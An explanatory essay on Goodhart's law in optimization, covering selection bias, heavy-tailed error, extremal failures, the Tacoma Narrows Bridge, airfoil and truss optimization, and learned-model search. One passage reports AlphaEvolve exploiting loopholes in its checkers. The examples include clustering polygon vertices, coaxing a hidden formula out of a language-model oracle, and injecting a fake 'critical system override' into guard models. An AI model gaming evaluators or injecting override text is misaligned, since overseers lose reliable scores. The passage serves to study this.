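More testing helps against independent errors, but not against an error that all the tests share, such as a wrong load. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) treats scores that add up over many observations, and shows that when the options are truly equal, the first quarter of the observations produces half of the total bias. Quadrupling the number of tests therefore doubles the bias in the total score but halves it in the average.

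### Regressional Goodhart

When the candidates differ in true quality, part of a high score reflects that quality. But selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, an effect that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They model the score M as the goal G plus normally distributed noise. They call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects because it occurs with every inexact measure.

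The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Measure everything relative to the average candidate. Let G have variance a, let the error X be independent of it with variance b, and let both be normal. Then M = G + X has variance a + b, and its covariance with G is a. Write k = a/(a + b). The quantity G − kM has zero covariance with M, and for jointly normal variables this means that it is independent of M. Its average is therefore zero at every score, and so the expected true value at a score m is:

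E[G | M = m] = a/(a + b) · m

If the true strength of brackets has a standard deviation of 1 kN and the error in their scores has one of 0.5 kN, a bracket's true advantage over the average is expected to be 0.8 of its measured advantage. A bracket that scores 5 kN above average is therefore 4 kN above on average, and one that scores 10 kN above is 8 kN above. The shortfall doubles from 1 to 2 kN, but the second bracket is still expected to be much stronger. With normal error, optimizing harder continues to produce stronger brackets on average.

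Strength usually has a physical ceiling, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works out a case in which the true value G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Once the minimum score is above 1, exponential error means that raising it by a given amount cuts every candidate's chance of reaching it by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad candidates that reach it stops changing. If the errors average 0.1, the mean true value of those candidates levels off at about 0.9, no matter how high the scores go.

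### When extreme errors are not rare enough

The reassuring result for normal error depends on how quickly large errors become rare. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, two moderate deviations are far more likely than one very large one. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and a design scores 8 above average, a true value 4 above average plus an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as an average true value plus an error of 8.

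If the probability density of large errors instead falls only as the inverse fourth power of their size, the comparison reverses, and an average design with an error of 8 becomes about 190 times as likely as the even split.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) describes how, with heavy-tailed error, selection gradually comes to act only on the error. The true value rises at first, then falls back as the score keeps climbing. The table shows this for true values with a standard deviation of 1 and two kinds of error, each with a variance of 3. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the fourth-power tail just described.

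| Score above average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value, normal error | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Expected true value, heavy-tailed error | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed evaluator is the better guide because most of its errors are small. A team that compared the two evaluators on ordinary designs could well prefer it, and would discover only after a strong search that it is the worse guide for the highest-scoring designs.

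Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in a score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of designs scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all designs as the threshold rises, and the benefit of optimizing disappears. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit.

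*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives rough thresholds for how selective a search can safely be. If a search keeps a smaller fraction of candidates than the threshold, the scores carry little information about which of the top candidates is better. When the score has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and the error is normally distributed, a search can keep as few as one candidate in 50 billion. If the error follows a power law, the paper advises keeping at least the top 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

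There is little direct evidence on whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which are learned models that score a language model's answers during training. They looked at the scores of tens of thousands of text sequences and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The results looked mostly light-tailed, though the researchers could explore only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Engineering simulations may well be different, because a software fault can produce errors with no natural limit on their size.

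### When the error depends on the design

Thomas and Kwa note that when error is independent of true value, selecting for the score gives an expected true value no lower than that of a random pick, even in the heavy-tailed case. This protection disappears if some designs are harder to evaluate than others.

Suppose a bracket must carry 10 kN. Conventional brackets can actually carry 12 kN, while unusual, branching brackets can carry only 9 kN. A simulation estimates each bracket's capacity with a normally distributed error that averages zero. The standard deviation of the error is 0.5 kN for conventional brackets and 2 kN for branching ones, whose shape the simulation handles poorly.

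| Number of each kind | Average best score, conventional | Average best score, branching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 kN | 9.0 kN |
| 10 | 12.8 kN | 12.1 kN |
| 30 | 13.0 kN | 13.1 kN |
| 10,000 | 13.9 kN | 16.7 kN |

A small search usually picks a conventional bracket, while a large one almost always picks a branching bracket, which fails at 9 kN. Picking at random would have been better than the large search, since half the brackets are sound. Both searches use the same simulation, which has no bias toward either kind of bracket.

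Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which the error is unbiased and light-tailed at every true value, but only candidates with middling true values have any error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling candidates. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, training too hard against a reward model made the answers worse. Light-tailed, independent error would not do that, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause was a similar dependence between error and true value.

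Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the theory to dependent errors. If goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected goal among candidates above a high threshold m is approximately:

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m

They assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which keeps the fraction positive, so the goal still rises with the score. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks to zero. Without their assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point.

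In the heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly in candidates with a low true value, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts that expected value to a quarter. Oddly, a lighter tail within this family makes it fall faster. The example is artificial, but it shows that predicting the outcome requires knowing which designs have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

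A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post argued that independence is implausible for most cases people worry about, because a proxy typically works in the familiar domain and breaks down elsewhere. (That breakdown is extremal Goodhart, which needs no random error at all.)

### Shrinking the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the score as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what one would expect of a design before evaluating it. If the prior is normal with mean m₀ and variance τ, and the evaluator's error is normal with variance σ², Bayes' rule gives the estimate:

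σ²/(σ² + τ) · m₀ + τ/(σ² + τ) · V

This estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the score. The noisier the evaluator, the further the estimate shrinks towards the prior mean. The weight on the score is the same fraction as in the regressional Goodhart calculation.

Suppose past brackets of this type average 10 kN with a standard deviation of 1 kN, and the new one must carry 11 kN.

| | Bracket A | Bracket B |
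|---|---|---|
| Score | 13.0 kN | 12.5 kN |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1.5 kN | 0.5 kN |
| Weight on the score | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Corrected estimate | 10.9 kN | 12.0 kN |
| Chance of carrying 11 kN | 46% | 99% |

Bracket A has the higher score, but B is a much safer choice. When all the errors have the same variance and all the designs share a prior, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. The optimizer still picks the same bracket, but the engineer now knows it is weaker than it looked and can add material.

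*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer (2019)* gives a short proof that the correction removes the curse. The corrected estimate is the average true value given all the scores. Because the scores determine which design is chosen, the expected disappointment is zero for every possible set of scores, however many candidates there are. Choosing by the corrected estimate also gives a true value at least as high, on average, as choosing by the raw score.

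### What the correction depends on

The proof assumes that the true values follow the prior. If they don't, the expected disappointment is zero only according to the engineer's beliefs. Suppose the new candidates average 9 kN instead of 10. The corrected estimate is then 0.2 kN too high for bracket B and 0.7 kN too high for bracket A. A wrong prior causes the largest errors where the evaluator is noisiest, which is also where the correction matters most. A very vague prior puts nearly all the weight on the score and so corrects almost nothing.

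The error model matters just as much. If the engineer believes A's score is as accurate as B's, the formula reduces 13 kN to 12.4 kN, and A looks like the better bracket again.

Assumptions about the tails can change the answer even more. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a correction for randomized product tests at Meta. Their formula shrinks moderate results but leaves very large ones almost unchanged, because it allows for a few product changes with truly large effects. For a score 10 above average, with a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, ordinary shrinkage gives an estimated true value of 2.5, and their formula gives about 8.9. If the error has the heavy tail from the earlier table, the estimate is 0.41. For an optimized design, the lowest estimate may be the most realistic, since an extremely high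 score is often a sign of a fault in the simulation, but we can't tell from the score alone which of the three is right.

Mudd and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of selection. If a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass, shrinkage needs no further adjustment. If it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the passing results, the analysis must model that selection explicitly. An engineer who reruns a simulation of the same bracket with different settings until it passes is making the second kind of selection, which the formula above would not correct for.

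Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from, and proposes a rule that needs no prior. The designer sets a required value and picks the design that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it. For a requirement of 11 kN, bracket A can tolerate an error of 1.3 standard deviations and bracket B an error of 3, so B wins again. But the rule still uses the raw scores, and in a large search, luck will often be why one design appears to tolerate the most error. An independent second evaluation of the winner avoids this bias.

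Priors usually come from experience with earlier designs, and Mudd and colleagues estimate theirs from past experiments. This works as long as the new candidates resemble the old ones. But a strong search can produce brackets unlike any built before, and neither the average strength of past brackets nor the simulation's past accuracy is a reliable guide to those.

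## Designs outside the range where the model was checked

Compression tests on 18 cm steel rods with cross-sections between 60 and 200 mm² would confirm the stress formula, because all of those rods yield before they buckle. Rods below about 52 mm² buckle first, and a search for the lightest rod leads to the thin sizes that nobody tested.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. Optimization reaches conditions where the proxy's relation to the goal no longer holds, so the proxy fails. This can happen in two ways.

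They call one of them model insufficiency. A single relationship holds everywhere, but the model is too simple to represent it, and the error is small where people collected their data. Suppose the true benefit of a design change of size x is x − 0.01x³. For x up to 2, the cubic term reduces the benefit by at most 4 percent, so the line y = x fits well. That line predicts a benefit of 10 for a change of size 10. The true benefit peaks at about 3.8, when x is about 5.8, and falls to zero at x = 10.

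The other is a change in regime, which they write as:

G = M + x if M ≤ a

G = M + y if M > a

Here M is the measure, G is the goal, and x and y are different offsets. A perfect fit below a gives no information about y. The rod has such a change at 52 mm², where buckling takes over from yielding. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. A gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design tolerance, and the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the layer of air nearest the ground.

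The difference affects how tests should be planned. Measurements at x = 2 or below would reveal the cubic term if they were accurate to 1 percent. But no test on rods above 52 mm², however precise, would reveal that thinner ones buckle. To discover that, the engineer needs a theory of buckling or a test in which a thin rod fails.

### When the boundary picks the winner

Garrabrant illustrates extremal Goodhart with points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. One coordinate is the proxy and the other is the goal, and the two are correlated. He discards every point beyond a fixed distance from the centre, because only points inside that circle are possible. The optimizer draws some number of points and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

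The table works this out for standard deviations of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 4.

| Proxy score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws per point above this score, with the circle | 6 | 50 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| Average goal at this score, no circle | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Average goal at this score, with the circle | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

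Up to about a thousand draws, searching harder improves both the proxy and the goal. With more draws, the goal falls and the winner approaches the point where the proxy is 4 and the goal is 0, which is no better than average. The circle excludes only about 0.3 percent of all points, so a sample of ordinary points would hardly reveal it.

The goal falls because points near the edge leave little room for it. With a proxy score of 3.9, the goal can be at most 0.9. Something similar can happen with brackets. Stiff brackets may also tend to be strong because some brackets contain more steel than others. But if the amount of steel is fixed and a search pushes stiffness as far as it will go, the last gains in stiffness come from using steel that would otherwise add strength.

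In this example, harder selection eventually worsens performance on the goal, even though every proxy score is exact. With normally distributed random error, harder selection kept improving performance on average.

### Whether the two effects are really distinct

A reader of Garrabrant's taxonomy asked whether extremal Goodhart is just a special case of regressional Goodhart, since in both the point with the best proxy score is not the one that best meets the goal. Garrabrant replied that it is not, although regressional Goodhart is always present to some degree. Regressional Goodhart alone only keeps optimization from finding the best point, whereas extremal Goodhart makes strong optimization work against the goal.

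*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all. If taller people are on average better at basketball, height is an imperfect measure of ability, but it is no worse a measure among the very tall. The post suggests reserving the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. Manheim replied by citing his paper with Garrabrant and his later posts on selection and control, which he thought might clarify the difference between the two effects.

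A decline in the goal doesn't show which effect caused it, because heavy-tailed random error can also eliminate the benefit of selection. A second evaluation is more informative. An independent test of the same bracket will probably reveal the problem if random error made the bracket look strong. But if the formula no longer applies, repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer, so the second evaluation has to use a method that is valid for the new design. The two effects can also occur together. The branching brackets in the previous section had random errors in their scores, but the errors were large only because the shapes were unusual.

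### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables, and trusses or girders along its sides keep it from bending too much. Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, first planned the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with trusses 25 feet deep and a main span of 2,600 feet, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1*. He estimated the cost at $11 million. By most accounts, the Public Works Administration, the federal agency the state had asked for money, considered this too high. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge designer from New York, offered a lighter design for about $7 million, and the state built it.

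Moisseiff replaced the 25-foot-deep trusses in Eldridge's plan with solid girders only 8 feet deep. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* puts the girders' depth at 1/350 of the main span, compared with about 1/104 for Eldridge's trusses. The deck was also unprecedentedly narrow, at 1/72 of the span. For a given amount of steel along the top and bottom edges, a girder's bending stiffness grows roughly with the square of its depth, so going from 25 feet to 8 would leave about a tenth of the stiffness.

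The design went beyond earlier practice, but WSDOT notes that it fully met the requirements of accepted theory. In that theory, called deflection theory, a long, heavy cable resists much of the traffic load by itself, so the deck needs less stiffening. Designers had been using the theory for decades to make decks shallower. The Golden Gate Bridge is longer than the Williamsburg Bridge but has a far shallower truss, and the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge of 1939 continued the trend. Engineers treated wind as a sideways push, and the historian David Billington found among them "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all".

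The bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate. Their first conclusion in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) was that the bridge could safely resist the static forces designers usually considered (quoted in STRUCTURE magazine, 2022).

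A static check compares a steady load with the strength of the structure. It leaves out that a moving deck changes the flow of air around it, and so changes the force on itself. A much simplified equation for the twisting of the deck shows why this matters:

Jθ″ + (c − aU)θ′ + kθ = 0

Here θ is the angle of twist, θ′ and θ″ are its rate of change and its acceleration, J is the deck's resistance to angular acceleration, and k is its stiffness. The structure's own damping is c, U is the wind speed, and a depends on the shape of the deck. While U is below c/a, any twisting dies away. Above c/a, the wind adds more energy in each swing than the damping removes, and the twisting grows until something breaks. The strength of the steel doesn't appear in the equation. (In reality a also depends on how fast the deck twists, which is one way that stiffness affects the threshold.)

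Engineers call this torsional flutter. According to WSDOT, it usually occurs in winds of around 100 miles an hour, but this deck had so little resistance to twisting that the flutter started at a much lower wind speed. In WSDOT's account, a cable band slipped shortly after 10 a.m., the deck changed from waving up and down to twisting, and the twisting then sustained itself. Experts still disagree about parts of this sequence.

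As long as decks were stiff and heavy, flutter started only in winds stronger than a bridge would meet, so static checks were enough. More slender decks lowered that threshold until ordinary winds exceeded it. The static formulas were as accurate as before, but they did not describe flutter, which would now destroy the bridge.

Engineers had encountered this regime before. Four months after the collapse, the engineering professor J. K. Finch listed more than a century of suspension bridge failures, many of them in wind, and wrote that these difficulties "had simply been forgotten". John Roebling had deliberately designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable in wind. The last major failure had been in 1889, so the designers of the 1930s had no recent experience of one.

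Cost seems to have decided the choice between Moisseiff's plan and Eldridge's. The state's own experts had called Moisseiff's plan "fundamentally unsound", and WSDOT quotes their complaint that it made the bridge lighter and narrower than any before "in the interests of economy and cheapness". Engineers who later studied Eldridge's plan believe his bridge would still be standing. But slender decks also appealed to designers for their looks. According to WSDOT, by the early 1930s designers wanted a deck to be visually simple and structurally flexible, and Moisseiff called his bridge the most beautiful in the world.

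Economy and taste thus pushed designs in the same direction, and the accepted theory contained no constraint to stop them. If designers had needed to keep the bridge stable in wind, the cheapest acceptable design would have been stiffer. The 1950 replacement has a deeper and wider truss, slots in the deck that let air through, and hydraulic dampers. *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports no wind damage to it. The case is an imperfect example of strong optimization, because nobody compared thousands of designs. But the profession moved in one direction for three decades, and that was enough to take its designs outside the range its experience covered.

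### Wings optimized for one flight condition

Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at MIT, ran into a similar problem with a computer doing the search. An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. In 1987 he had designed one by traditional methods for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft, and Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, tried to improve it by minimizing drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. (The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed. It changes during flight.)

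With no constraints on the shape, the airfoil soon became so thin that nobody could build it. After several attempts Drela settled on a set of constraints that fixed its thickness at two places, the angles of its front and back edges, and its tendency to pitch the nose down. With 40 free parameters for the shape, the optimizer then reduced the drag by about 16 percent. (Drela's text says 13 percent, but his drag figures give 16.)

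Drela then computed the drag at other lift coefficients. As he gave the optimizer more parameters, the range in which the new airfoil was better shrank to almost nothing. He concluded that, in practice, adding parameters made the "optimized" airfoils considerably worse.

The cause was a small bump that the optimizer had added to the wing. At low speeds, air separates from the wing's surface for a short distance, becomes turbulent and reattaches. The pocket of air underneath, called a separation bubble, causes drag, and the bump filled it. But the bubble moves along the wing as the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump and forms a bigger bubble than a smooth wing would have. At higher lift, the turbulence moves forward quickly and the wing soon stalls.

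Drela next minimized a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, and the optimizer produced an airfoil with two bumps. With six lift coefficients, it produced one with six. The six-bump airfoil had slightly less drag than the original over the lower part of the range, apart from a small penalty between the bumps. Drela said that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen this "rather silly" solution.

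Drela found the same pattern at jet speeds. Starting from a well-known airfoil at Mach 0.74, or 74 percent of the speed of sound, the optimizer first cut drag by 40 percent, partly by thinning the wing wherever the single thickness constraint didn't apply. This left too little room for the structure inside. Drela replaced that constraint with a limit on strain across the whole load-bearing part of the wing. Drag still fell by 37 percent, because the new shape removed the shock wave that had caused much of it. At lower Mach numbers, though, a strong shock formed and drag was considerably higher than before, and just above Mach 0.74 drag rose steeply.

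When the objective included four Mach numbers between 0.68 and 0.76, the result looked like a real improvement over the original across the range, although it still had a slight bump for each of the four conditions. Twenty years later, Poole, Allen and Rendall (2018), in *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, still described drag minimization at one fixed condition as the most common form of the problem. They warned that the shock-free shapes it can produce may perform poorly at other conditions.

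Drela blamed his formulation of the problem, not the optimization technique, which he said gave the "demonstrably correct answer". The formulation relied on an unwritten assumption that an airfoil with low drag at one condition would have fairly low drag at neighbouring ones. This is usually true of airfoils that people draw, because their surfaces are smooth and have no features that work at only one condition. The optimizer had enough freedom to produce airfoils for which it was false.

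His rule of thumb is that the number of flight conditions in the objective has to grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters. Describing an arbitrary airfoil typically takes about 100 parameters, and each added flight condition requires more computation. Using fewer parameters reduces the computation but may exclude much better designs.

### How a search climbs a learned model's errors

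Drela's evaluator solved equations of fluid flow. When no such equations are available, or solving them takes too long, engineers can train a model on previously tested designs, then search for the design with the highest predicted score. If they can't run new tests during the search, the method is called offline optimization.

The simplest search is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the design in the direction where the predicted score rises fastest. The slope of the predicted score is the sum of the true score's slope and the slope of the model's error. Far from the best design, the true slope is usually larger, so the search makes real progress. Near the best design, the true slope shrinks towards zero but the error's slope may not, and from there the search mostly follows the error. It may leave the region with data, and because nobody tests the new designs, the model isn't corrected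 as its predictions keep rising.

The effect gets worse as the number of design variables grows. Suppose a machine part has 1,000 dimensions, and each deviates from its ideal value by between −0.1 and 0.1. The part's true score is minus the sum of the squared deviations. A perfect part scores 0, and a random one scores about −3.3. An engineer tests 10,000 random parts, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.3, and fits a linear model to the results.

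Positive and negative deviations are equally harmful, so the correct slope for every dimension is zero. Noise typically shifts the fitted slopes away from zero by about 0.06. The model looks very accurate on new random parts, with a typical error of 0.14.

An optimizer that maximizes the predicted score moves every dimension to 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the sign of that slope. The errors, which mostly cancelled in a random part, now all add up. The model predicts a score of about 1.2, which is higher than any part can achieve, but the true score is −10, the lowest possible.

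Each dimension is still within its tested range, so checking each one separately would find nothing wrong, but the combination lies far outside the data. The example is extreme because a linear model always sends the search to a corner. A neural network can represent curves and would probably do better here, but it still has errors in regions without data, and gradient ascent would find them just as well.

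*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, warns of spurious optimization that gives misleadingly high estimates outside the training data. Trabucco and colleagues introduced one way to address this in 2021, called conservative objective models. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes these models as trained to give a lower bound on the score, which curbs over-optimism about unfamiliar designs. Plain gradient ascent and conservative models are both still standard baselines for newer methods.

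Benchmark results in this field need careful reading because the oracle, a separate scoring function that evaluates proposed designs, can be inaccurate. An inaccurate oracle can overrate the same unfamiliar designs that the learned model overrates. In 2022 Trabucco and colleagues published Design-Bench, a collection of tasks such as choosing DNA sequences and the body shapes of simulated robots. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) used a version in which each method proposes 128 designs for the oracle to score. The study left out three tasks because earlier work had marked their oracles as highly inaccurate and noisy.

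The study's main comparison also used only the best of the 128 designs. That suits a laboratory that can test all 128 and keep one, but it is a poor measure of safety because a method could propose 127 failures and one success and still score well. An engineer who builds only the design with the highest predicted score needs to know how often that design fails.

Naive search can produce good designs even when a gap between prediction and truth shows that it is exploiting the model's errors. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied gradient ascent to a learned model of the DNA sequences that control gene activity. The researchers expected the search to find sequences that the model scored too highly. The model's predictions did keep rising in a way that the oracle's scores did not, but the sequences still performed well. The researchers suspected that the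 cause was the nature of such sequences or the way they had divided their data, but they left the question open.

### Searches that exploited their checkers

Even an evaluator program written by people can have regions where it gives wrong answers. Some of the clearest examples come from mathematics, where people can determine afterwards whether a solution was valid.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite computer programs. An evaluator runs and scores each program, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round. These programs are often search methods, and each may try millions of candidates within a time limit. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It improved on the best known solution in 23 of them and matched it in 36, according to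 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

Terence Tao, one of the four authors, describes an instance in *math discovery at scale*. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at equal distances from it. The team wanted a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distances from it. Computers usually store distances as rounded numbers, so the first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve quickly passed this check by placing many of the vertices in almost the same spot.

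If the vertices form two tiny clusters of at least four each, every vertex is almost the same distance from all the vertices in the other cluster. The polygon therefore passes, although it doesn't solve Erdős's problem.

The team changed the score by scaling each polygon to a fixed overall size and dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. A shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million, so squeezing vertices together no longer improves the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three equidistant neighbours, which mathematicians had already found, but none in which every vertex has four.

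Another problem is to find the largest flat shape, or "sofa", that can move round a corner in a corridor. A program describes the movement as a list of positions. If the checker looks only at those positions, the sofa can pass through a wall while moving from one to the next. To prevent this, the team counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stay inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve still came within 0.02 percent of the optimal area.

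For a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a proven volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. The team believes the true volume is about 1.84, which would mean that strict checking lowered the score by less than 2 percent. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic (which tracks the largest possible rounding error) and making worst-case assumptions wherever a measurement is uncertain. He adds that designing a checker without loopholes takes considerable human effort.

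Language models are harder to secure as checkers. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden mathematical function, partly by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that knew the answer. The model had instructions never to reveal the function, but some questions led it to mention the formula, and the best programs got it to do so as quickly as possible. The team then restricted the model to answering yes or no, and counted anything else as yes. This stopped the model from revealing the formula, but its answers were often wrong, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the team had hoped.

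Errors in such a model can also push a search away from a correct solution. In a logic puzzle, programs questioned three guards, played by cheap language models, to find a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve found questions that guarantee the prize if the guards follow the rules, but the guards misunderstood the convoluted wording and the average winnings were $83. Rewording the questions raised this to $94. Later versions claimed a system error or a "critical system override" and told the guards to speak only the truth. This attack on the guards averaged the full $110, so the evaluator scored it above the correct strategy.

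Another of the team's experiments closely resembles the case of Drela's airfoils. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a method of tiling an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible for every n, but scored the programs only when n was a perfect square, such as 9, 16 or 25. Because the search optimized only the score, it found programs that were optimal for every perfect square but inconsistent for other sizes.

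Mathematicians who have used AlphaEvolve since then describe similar difficulties. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the task was to find a quantity that reliably decreases as a procedure simplifies a geometric shape step by step. Most of the work went into revising the scoring and the rest of the set-up to match the mathematical goal. This included defining exactly when the quantity has to fall and how long it may stay level. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that without a carefully shaped score, this kind of search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the evaluator.

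Mathematicians can use exact arithmetic to settle whether two distances are equal, so once the team knew about the loophole in the polygon problem, they could close it. Structural engineers don't have this advantage, because they check designs with a physical model that holds only within some range. Calculating more precisely doesn't extend that range, so the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have passed even an exact static analysis.

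## Topology-optimized structures and loads outside the specification

A structure can also fail because its designers left out a load, even if the physical model is accurate for every load they listed. This happens easily with topology optimization, a method for computing where to place material within a given space.

Topology optimization usually seeks the stiffest structure by minimizing compliance, a measure of how much the structure gives under a load. The main constraint is usually a limit on the amount of material. For a single force, compliance is the force multiplied by the distance its point of application moves in the direction of the force. Doubling the force also doubles that distance, so compliance grows with the square of the load.

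### Choosing bars from a dense grid

A truss consists of straight bars joined at nodes. To optimize its layout, an engineer marks out a grid of nodes, fixes some of them to a wall or the ground, and lists the possible bars between them. The optimizer divides a given volume of material among these bars, and any bar that receives none disappears from the design.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, study this problem. With a single listed load, it is:

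minimize fᵀx subject to A(t)x = f, t₁ + … + tₘ = V, and tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here f is the vector of forces on the nodes, x is the vector of node displacements, tᵢ is the volume of bar i, and V is the total volume. The compliance is fᵀx. The stiffness matrix of the truss is A(t) = t₁b₁b₁ᵀ + … + tₘbₘbₘᵀ, where each vector bᵢ depends on the position and material of bar i.

Differentiating the compliance c with respect to the volume of one bar gives:

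∂c/∂tᵢ = −(bᵢᵀx)²

The quantity bᵢᵀx is proportional to the bar's strain, its change in length divided by its length. So extra material helps most in the bars with the most strain. A bar that carries none of the listed load has no strain, and moving its material to a strained bar lowers the compliance. (The theorem on omitted attributes rests on the same kind of exchange.)

Suppose a horizontal bar and a vertical bar of equal length hold a joint, and the only load in the specification is a horizontal force of 1. In suitable units, putting all the material into the horizontal bar gives a compliance of 1. Moving 1 percent of it to the vertical bar raises the compliance to 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the optimizer leaves the vertical bar out. The joint then cannot resist a vertical force.

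With the 1 percent in place, a vertical force of 0.1 would give a compliance of 0.1²/0.01 = 1, about the same as under the main load. A force a tenth as large needs only a hundredth of the material because compliance grows with the square of the load. Protection against small stray loads can therefore take very little material, but the optimizer still removes it.

### Two optimal trusses that can hardly stand

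Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's smallest example has six nodes, two of them fixed, and one specified load. The optimal truss has five bars and a compliance of 16.000. One bar can rotate freely around the node at one end, so even a tiny non-horizontal force at its other end meets no resistance.

A count of the bars shows that the truss has other weaknesses too. Each of the four free nodes can move in two directions, which makes eight independent movements, and each bar can resist only one combination of them. Five bars leave at least three movements without resistance. (Real joints would add a little stiffness, because they don't turn as freely as the model assumes.)

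Their second truss is a cantilever, a structure held at only one end, on a grid of nine by nine nodes with 2,040 possible bars. The left column of nodes is fixed, and the listed load pulls down on the middle node of the right column. If the compliance under this load is 1, a stray load only 0.5 percent as large, at a badly chosen node, gives a compliance of more than 8.4.

If the truss were equally stiff in both places, the stray load would give a compliance of 0.005², or 0.000025. The truss is therefore more than 336,000 times as flexible under the stray load as under the listed one. In the model, the small load moves its node about 1,700 times as far as the main load moves the end of the cantilever. The equations hold only for small movements, so no real truss would match that figure, but part of this one is close to a loose linkage.

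Yonekura and Kanno (2009), in *Global Optimization of Robust Truss Topology via Mixed Integer Semidefinite Programming*, write that optimal trusses are often unstable. In their example, the truss that the optimizer builds from 22 possible bars resists only nine of ten independent movements.

### The price of repair

To repair their trusses, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski enlarged the set of loads to all loads Qe, where e is any vector of length at most 1. In the simplest case, the columns of the matrix Q are the listed load and small stray loads in every direction perpendicular to it. The loads Qe then fill an ellipsoid that is long in the direction of the listed load and short in the others. The compliance is at most τ for all of these infinitely many loads exactly when a single matrix, A(t) − QQᵀ/τ, has no negative eigenvalue.

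Designing the small truss for stray loads of up to 10 percent added three bars, which contain about 3.5 percent of the material. The truss then had eight bars for its eight movements. Its compliance under the listed load rose from 16.000 to 16.148, or 0.9 percent.

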